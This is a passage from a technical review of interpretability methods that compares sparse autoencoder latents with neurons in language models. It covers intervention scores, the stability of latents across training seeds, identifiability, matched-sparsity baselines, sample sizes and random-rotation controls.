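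$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $G(x)$ produces ordinary continuations, $G_I(x)$ produces continuations with the intervention, and $p(z\mid\cdot)$ is the probability the scorer gives the description after reading one. If the average log probability of "reputation" rises from −12 to −9, the score is 3.

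A strong enough intervention makes almost any direction look interpretable, since the model may then write the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they move the model's next-token probabilities on average (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents of a trained SAE scored higher than latents of an SAE with random weights, especially under stronger interventions. They also scored higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions of other latents. Training had therefore found directions with unusually coherent effects. Without scores for neurons, we can't say whether the trained latents would also have scored higher than neurons.

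Latents with higher intervention scores tended to have slightly lower fuzzing scores. One latent made the model write words related to reputation, but the description of its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. Intervention and fuzzing scores use different descriptions, and fuzzing tests the latent's encoder while the intervention tests its decoder direction. An average fuzzing score is therefore a poor guide to how well people can understand what the units of a basis do.

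A coherent effect doesn't prove that the model uses the direction either. A direction built from the model's output weights to make words about reputation more likely could score well even if no part of the model ever wrote along it. The circuit tests are better here because they remove activity the model itself produced.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

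Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs that were wider or had more active latents per token shared a smaller fraction. Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

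*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the overlap depends on settings. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token and about 56% with 128, but almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent is active. Researchers may therefore be able to discard many unstable latents without training a second SAE.

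Unstable latents can have good descriptions. On average, latents shared by more seeds had higher detection scores, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these scored 0.865 and responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to something else.

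The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of SAE, 2% of the latents met the strict criterion for a match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier, and description scores did not consistently improve with more text. These matching rates may be too high for independent runs. In two of three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights.

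An average description score can therefore be quite repeatable even when the units being scored are not. The score reflects what a training method tends to find in a model and doesn't identify one set of directions as the model's own.

### Different axes for the same space

Two SAEs can learn different directions that span the same space. Suppose part of a model's activity lies in a plane and is spread evenly over all angles. One SAE might represent it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. By symmetry, they do equally well. But the cosine between a direction in one set and its nearest neighbour in the other is 0.5, so the two SAEs share no latents by the strict criterion.

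*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that something like this is common. Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in other runs, but they concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do. Unstable latents also affect reconstruction and the model's predictions less than stable ones do, and they more often respond to rare surface forms. Both findings suggest that instability is less damaging than the raw percentages imply, but neither is a reason to prefer one run's axes within such a subspace.

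The size of the SAE is another arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Latents that resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated information already there. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, one SAE on GPT-2 had a latent for "make sure", and an SAE half its size had nothing similar.

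To test whether latents can be divided, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" and explained 55% of their variance. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% in a space of 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions do share structure. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents that included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

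Leask and colleagues use colours and shapes to explain why larger SAEs would combine features. A small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination. Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and both are present at strength 1. Both SAEs can reconstruct the vector exactly, but the small SAE's activations add up to 2, while the larger SAE uses a single activation of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ and so has a lower sparsity penalty.

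"Blue square" is about as easy to describe as "blue", so description scores don't show whether the model handles colour and shape separately. If anything, the combinations have an unfair advantage in tests with random inactive passages because they are active less often. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible for a tool but means giving up the claim that one size finds the model's own units.

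### Stable directions with unstable activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a stricter standard for repeatability. An SAE is identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data yield nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that the first does not guarantee the second. A small example shows why. Take the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and allow two active latents. Then

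$$(1,1) = 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) = 0.25\cdot(1,0) + 1.25\cdot(0.6,0.8) .$$

Both versions are exact and equally sparse by L0, but they differ in whether the second or third latent is active. Two SAEs could therefore have identical decoders and still need different descriptions.

For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token, the matched sets of active latents had an average intersection over union of 0.398, equivalent to sharing about 23 of the 40. Letting latents take negative values raised this to 0.631, or about 31 of 40. But a latent that takes both signs may need two descriptions, as gated neurons do, so some of this stability might come with lower description scores.

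Nelson and colleagues also added a penalty for directions that are too similar when used together, and an encoder that refines its output in several steps. On synthetic data, the full method was almost perfectly repeatable, with an intersection over union of 0.997. On Pythia, it had the best reconstruction of all the versions, but its intersection over union was only 0.375, slightly below the ordinary SAE's. They conclude that the main remaining obstacle for this version is optimisation.

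### Whether neurons win by default

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs, such as finding the true mechanism inside a model. If two runs yield conflicting mechanisms, they can't both be right. Unstable latents can still be interpretable, because a description can be true of a latent that no other run finds. Similarly, one can divide a city into postal districts or electoral wards and describe both accurately. Instability counts against the further claim that the SAE found divisions that already existed in the model.

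Neurons pass the repeatability test automatically because the architecture defines them, so analysing the same model again returns the same neurons. This lets researchers compare results about a particular neuron without first agreeing on an SAE. But any fixed list of directions passes just as easily, including a saved random rotation.

Training SAEs with different seeds on the same language model changes only the method's random choices. Retraining the language model with a new seed would be a harder test for neurons, but it would test whether similar neurons appear in a different model. A neuron can play a real part in one model and have no counterpart in another, so its absence from the second would not show that it was an artefact in the first.

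Instability is therefore a reason to doubt a basis, but repeatability alone is hardly evidence for one. The MLP's output coordinates are exactly as repeatable as its neurons, yet circuits built from the output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. The strongest evidence for SAE latents would come from circuits restricted to latents that recur across seeds. If those circuits stayed as small as the ones made of neurons, the latents' success could not depend on the chance outcome of a single training run.

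## What a fair comparison must hold constant

We could learn more about bases from description scores if one experiment varied the basis and the procedure separately. Most comparisons so far changed several things at once. For example, Paulo et al. and Ye et al. disagreed about how far sparsified neurons lag behind latents, but they used different explainers, test passages, dictionaries and values of $k$.

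### Splitting a score into effects

Suppose we score two bases with two procedures and try all four combinations. Statisticians call this a factorial design. We can write each of the four averages as

$$S_p(A) = \mu + b_A + c_p + d_{A,p} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_A$ is the effect of the basis, and $c_p$ is the effect of the procedure. The interaction $d_{A,p}$ is the remainder, which is positive if procedure $p$ works better on units of kind $A$ than the other terms predict.

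The invented scores below show four patterns. One procedure tests descriptions on passages from all activation levels, and the other tests them only on the passages with the highest activations.

| Pattern | Neurons, all levels | Latents, all levels | Neurons, top only | Latents, top only | Latents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.15 |
| No basis effect | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 |
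| Lead shrinks | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.15 and 0.05 |
| Lead reverses | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 and −0.05 |

An identical lead under both procedures, as in the top row, supports the view that interpretability is a property of the basis, although both procedures could share a bias. A reversal supports the procedure view, as long as both procedures are reasonable. In the bottom row, latents lead by 0.05 on average, but that average describes neither procedure. Let $b$ be the latents' basis effect and $d$ their interaction with the all-levels procedure. Their lead is then $2(b+d)$ under that procedure and $2(b-d)$ under the other. Here $b = 0.025$ and $d = 0.05$. The ranking reverses whenever the interaction is larger in magnitude than the basis effect.

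When one basis's lead over another shrinks, the change is harder to interpret than a reversal of their order. Scores can't exceed 1, so the gap may shrink just because both bases score near the top of the scale. Stretching the scale near 1 could remove that kind of interaction, but no rescaling that preserves the order of scores could remove a reversal.

### Conditions to match

| Condition | Bias if it differs between the bases |
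|---|---|
| L0 | The sparser basis has fewer weak activations to explain, which usually raises its scores. |
| Treatment of sign | A neuron looks polysemantic if one description must cover both signs. If we ignore negative activations, we leave part of its behaviour unscored. |
| Layer and site | The gap includes differences between places in the network. |
| Firing frequency | Random inactive passages seldom expose an overly broad description of a rare unit. |
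| Activation levels sampled | Top passages favour units whose weaker activations have no clear pattern. |
| Inactive passages | The basis with the easier passages gains. |
| Explainer | A weak explainer may miss some meanings of a polysemantic unit. |
| Scorer | A change of scorer can move an average by more than the gap between the bases. |
| Number of candidate units | If we pick the best unit for a concept, the larger basis gains by chance. |

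We can't always match L0 and firing frequency at the same time. If a dictionary of 260,000 latents has an L0 of 64, then 20,000 sign-split neurons would fire as rarely as the latents only if we kept about five per token, and those five would account for very little of the layer's output. It is better to match L0 for the main comparison, then repeat the comparison on pairs of neurons and latents that are active equally often.

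Where in the model the latents come from can affect scores more than the difference we want to measure. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, latents from Llama's residual stream had a median detection score of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for latents from an MLP's output, though both SAEs had 262,000 latents. Scores were also lower in the earliest layers.

The same activation threshold can keep many more activations in one layer than in another. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the Qwen 3 models, the smallest activation that survives a top-$k$ rule grows about tenfold from early to late layers, so they fix $k$ instead of the threshold. A neuron's contribution may also be larger than its activation suggests if its output vector is long. Ye and colleagues tried multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before choosing the top 10, but this barely changed the description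 score on Gemma, from 0.772 to 0.773.

The choice of inactive passages can make a perfect score misleading. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a latent that responds to "search" and related words and passed detection and fuzzing without an error. But the latent stays inactive on some occurrences of "search", and the random inactive passages included too few of these cases to reveal this.

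### Picking the best unit

Some tests look for the best unit for a concept instead of averaging over many units. Even if no unit is related to the concept, the units' correlations with it, measured on 100 examples, will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The best of 20,000 independent units will then have a correlation of about 0.40, and the best of 260,000 about 0.46.

Testing the chosen unit on new examples removes this kind of luck. Karvonen and colleagues do this in sparse probing, choosing latents on 4,000 examples and testing them on 1,000 others. But a larger set of directions is also more likely to contain one close to the concept, and new examples don't remove that advantage. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the best of 20,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.08 with any given concept direction, and the best of 260,000 has about 0.09. The closer direction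 does predict the concept slightly better, even though no training produced it.

We could even out the numbers by drawing 20,000 latents from the larger dictionary, but this might discard the one latent that came to represent the concept during training. A better method is to measure how much each basis gains over a random basis of the same size.

When the smaller basis wins, its lead can't be due to having more candidates. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron averaged higher than the best single latent in all nine of their comparisons on 113 classification tasks. Llama 3.1 8B has 28,672 sign-split neurons per layer, and the best neuron averaged an AUROC of 0.883. The best latent averaged 0.843 in a dictionary with about 32,000 latents per layer and did no better in one with 131,000, where it averaged 0.839.

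Two details complicate this result. Shabalin and Piotrowski report each task's score at the layer that did best on the test data, which raises the scores of both bases. They also describe the neurons in this test as sparsified in the main text but as dense in a table note. The difference could matter because sparsifying neurons lowered their probing accuracy in Ye and colleagues' tests.

### Averages over units and over activations

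An average score usually counts every unit equally. If unit $i$ has score $s_i$ and is active on a fraction $f_i$ of tokens, we could instead use the frequency-weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i} .$$

The plain average estimates the score of a unit picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average estimates the score of the unit behind an activation picked at random from the text. Suppose 99 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.90, while one is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.55. The plain average is about 0.90, and the weighted average is 0.61.

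Quirke and colleagues found a case in which this choice changes which latents score better. Weak activations are often hard to interpret. One ordinary latent, for example, responded to documentation inside Python code when strongly active and to all sorts of text when weakly active. To get rid of weak activations, the researchers trained skip transcoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1, and compared them with ordinary skip transcoders on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. The binary latents did at least as well in the plain average of fuzzing scores in every layer and at every sparsity, but they often did worse when the scores were weighted by frequency.

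The reason was a small number of binary latents that had no clear meaning and were active extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens. No ordinary latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the very frequent binary latents now carry the information that weak activations once carried.

On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, weighting did not reverse the result. The binary latents had higher $F_1$ scores in fuzzing both without weighting (0.880 to 0.779) and with it (0.801 to 0.658). A scorer that accepts every item in a balanced test gets an $F_1$ of 0.667. The comparison between latents rests on a single training run.

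Weighted averages are also much less precise than plain averages. The example above has 100 latents, the same number that Quirke and colleagues scored from each of four layers. One latent carries over 80% of the weight, so the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 1.4 latents, by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum_i f_i)^2/\sum_i f_i^2$. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they are active would give a better estimate of the weighted average.

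The plain average suits someone browsing a dictionary for interesting latents, but someone who wants to know how much of a typical computation has a good description needs the weighted one. One experiment suggests that frequency is a reasonable weight for this purpose. Quirke and colleagues sorted binary latents by fuzzing score into groups with equal numbers of activations, then removed one group at a time. Removing nearly any group had about the same effect on the language model's loss, although two groups with very high scores had a larger effect.

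### How many units to score

In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of the latents had fuzzing scores between 0.67 and 0.86. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.14. Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two bases, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of units we need from each basis is

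$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} .$$

For $\delta = 0.02$, this gives about 770 units per basis. With 100 units per basis, the smallest difference we could detect with the same reliability is about 0.055. Detecting the gap of 0.010 that Ye and colleagues found between sparsified neurons and SAE latents would take about 3,100 units per basis, because halving the difference quadruples the number of units needed.

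Some tests need larger samples. In *Sparse Transformer*, each score is an average over 100 neurons and has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.23. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take over 2,000 neurons per model. The sparse model's lead over a dense model of the same width was far larger than the margin of error. But a second dense model, with the same loss as the sparse one, scored only 0.062 lower than the first dense model, and that difference could be due to chance.

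Scoring the same units with both procedures makes an interaction easier to measure. If we used different units for every combination of basis and procedure, we would need about 1,540 units per combination to detect a change of 0.02 in the gap between bases. But latents that score well in fuzzing usually score well in detection too (the correlation is 0.74 in Paulo and colleagues' data), so scoring the same units both ways cancels much of the variation between them. If neurons' scores are as closely correlated, about 400 units per basis would be enough.

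The cost is modest. Five settings with two options each give 32 procedures, and applying all of them to 770 units from each of two bases produces about 49,000 scores. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for fuzzing, these would cost about $330 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, or $3,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These numbers apply only to the two sets of units compared. Showing that one training method produces better units than another also requires several training runs of each, because scoring more latents from one SAE can't show how much another SAE trained the same way would differ.

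### Baselines in order

The first baselines below check for faults in the test, and the last ones check what the model has learned. If a basis fails to beat an early baseline, there is little point in interpreting the later comparisons.

1. *Shuffled descriptions.* If units score as well with descriptions written for other units, the scorer doesn't need the right description.
2. *Random directions with the same activation rule.* If these score as well as the basis, sparsity and the natural clustering of text are enough to explain its scores. Paulo and colleagues kept the 50 strongest of 131,072 random directions on each token and got 0.55, against 0.76 for trained latents.
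3. *A random rotation of the MLP's activations, with matched sparsity.* If the rotated coordinates do as well as the neurons, the neurons' own axes are not special.
4. *Sparsified neurons, split by sign.* If learned latents do no better than these, their advantage over ordinary neurons comes from the activation rule and not from the learned directions.
5. *Random dictionaries.* These are the partly random SAEs of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They test whether the score depends on training the part that was fixed.
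6. *Untrained models.* If an SAE trained on a random language model scores as well, as Heap and colleagues found for large models, the score doesn't show that the language model has learned anything.

For the fourth baseline, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping about 64 neurons per token. A single value may favour one basis, so trying several is safer. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing SAEs over a range of L0 from 20 to 200, because many scores change with sparsity and an apparent improvement may only reflect a different L0. Their own PCA baseline doesn't follow this advice, since nearly all its components are active on every token.

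### The missing rotation

A random rotation is a stricter control than separate random directions. It produces exactly as many units as there are neurons, keeps them perpendicular, and loses no information until the activation rule removes some. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations, $\bar a$ its average over the text and $Q$ a random rotation, the units' activations are

$$\mathrm{TopK}\big(Q(a-\bar a)\big),$$

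where TopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. Without subtracting the average, some rotated coordinates could have such large constant offsets that the rule would keep them on nearly every token. The unrotated neurons need the same treatment, and both sets should be split by sign.

No published study seems to have matched sparsity across bases in a language model's MLP and then scored descriptions. *Network Dissection* matched sparsity in its rotation test, but on image classifiers. Godfrey and colleagues repeated that test on image networks with and without an activation function on the layer tested. The networks without one had far fewer units that matched concepts. This fits the idea that a nonlinearity encourages interpretable axes, though removing it also changes what the network learns.

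The closest study of language models is *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, which covers 12 models. For every unit in one model, the researchers used one set of sentences to find the most strongly correlated axis in another model, then measured the correlation again on different sentences. They then rotated the axes at random and repeated the search. A rotation leaves the number of axes unchanged, so both searches had the same number of candidates.

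The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with the rotated ones, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). It was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also predicted brain responses to sentences better, with average correlations of 0.065 versus 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 versus 0.052 in another.

This shows that the axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't replace the missing experiment. The researchers rotated the hidden states that pass from layer to layer, not the neurons inside an MLP, where there is more reason to expect special axes. They also didn't impose sparsity or write descriptions. If rotating MLP neurons changed description scores by only about 0.02, a test with 100 units of each kind would probably not detect the change.

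### Whether matching sparsity is fair

Training an SAE is largely a search for directions along which activations are sparse, so one could object that matching sparsity removes the advantage the SAE was meant to provide. Similarly, if a drug lowers blood pressure mainly by helping patients lose weight, a comparison of patients who weigh the same will miss most of its benefit. Sparsity can also be a practical requirement, as it was for Paulo and colleagues, who had to impose a top-$k$ rule on their random directions because their method of sampling passages only works with sparse units.

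The objection is right if we want to know whether people would understand a network better with an SAE than with its ordinary neurons. In that case, each basis should keep its own activation rule. But to test whether the learned directions are better, we have to use the same rule for both, because a threshold can make any direction sparse, including a random one. A fair study would report both comparisons.

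Matching L0 also doesn't remove the whole advantage of a sparse basis, because discarding the weaker activations loses less in such a basis. Suppose we keep the 64 largest activations in a layer with 10,240 neurons. In a randomly rotated basis, each coordinate is a sum over thousands of neurons, so its values should be close to normally distributed, and the 64 largest would hold about 6% of the vector's squared length. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that real neuron activations have a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. If the activations followed a Laplace distribution, which has this shape, the 64 largest would hold about 12%.

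So the neurons would retain about twice as much as their rotated versions at the same L0, even if their descriptions scored no better. A description score should therefore always come with the share of the layer's output that the units explain. If two bases have equal description scores at the same L0 but one explains far more of the output, that basis is better, and the matched comparison shows that its advantage is in how much it explains rather than in how well its units can be described.
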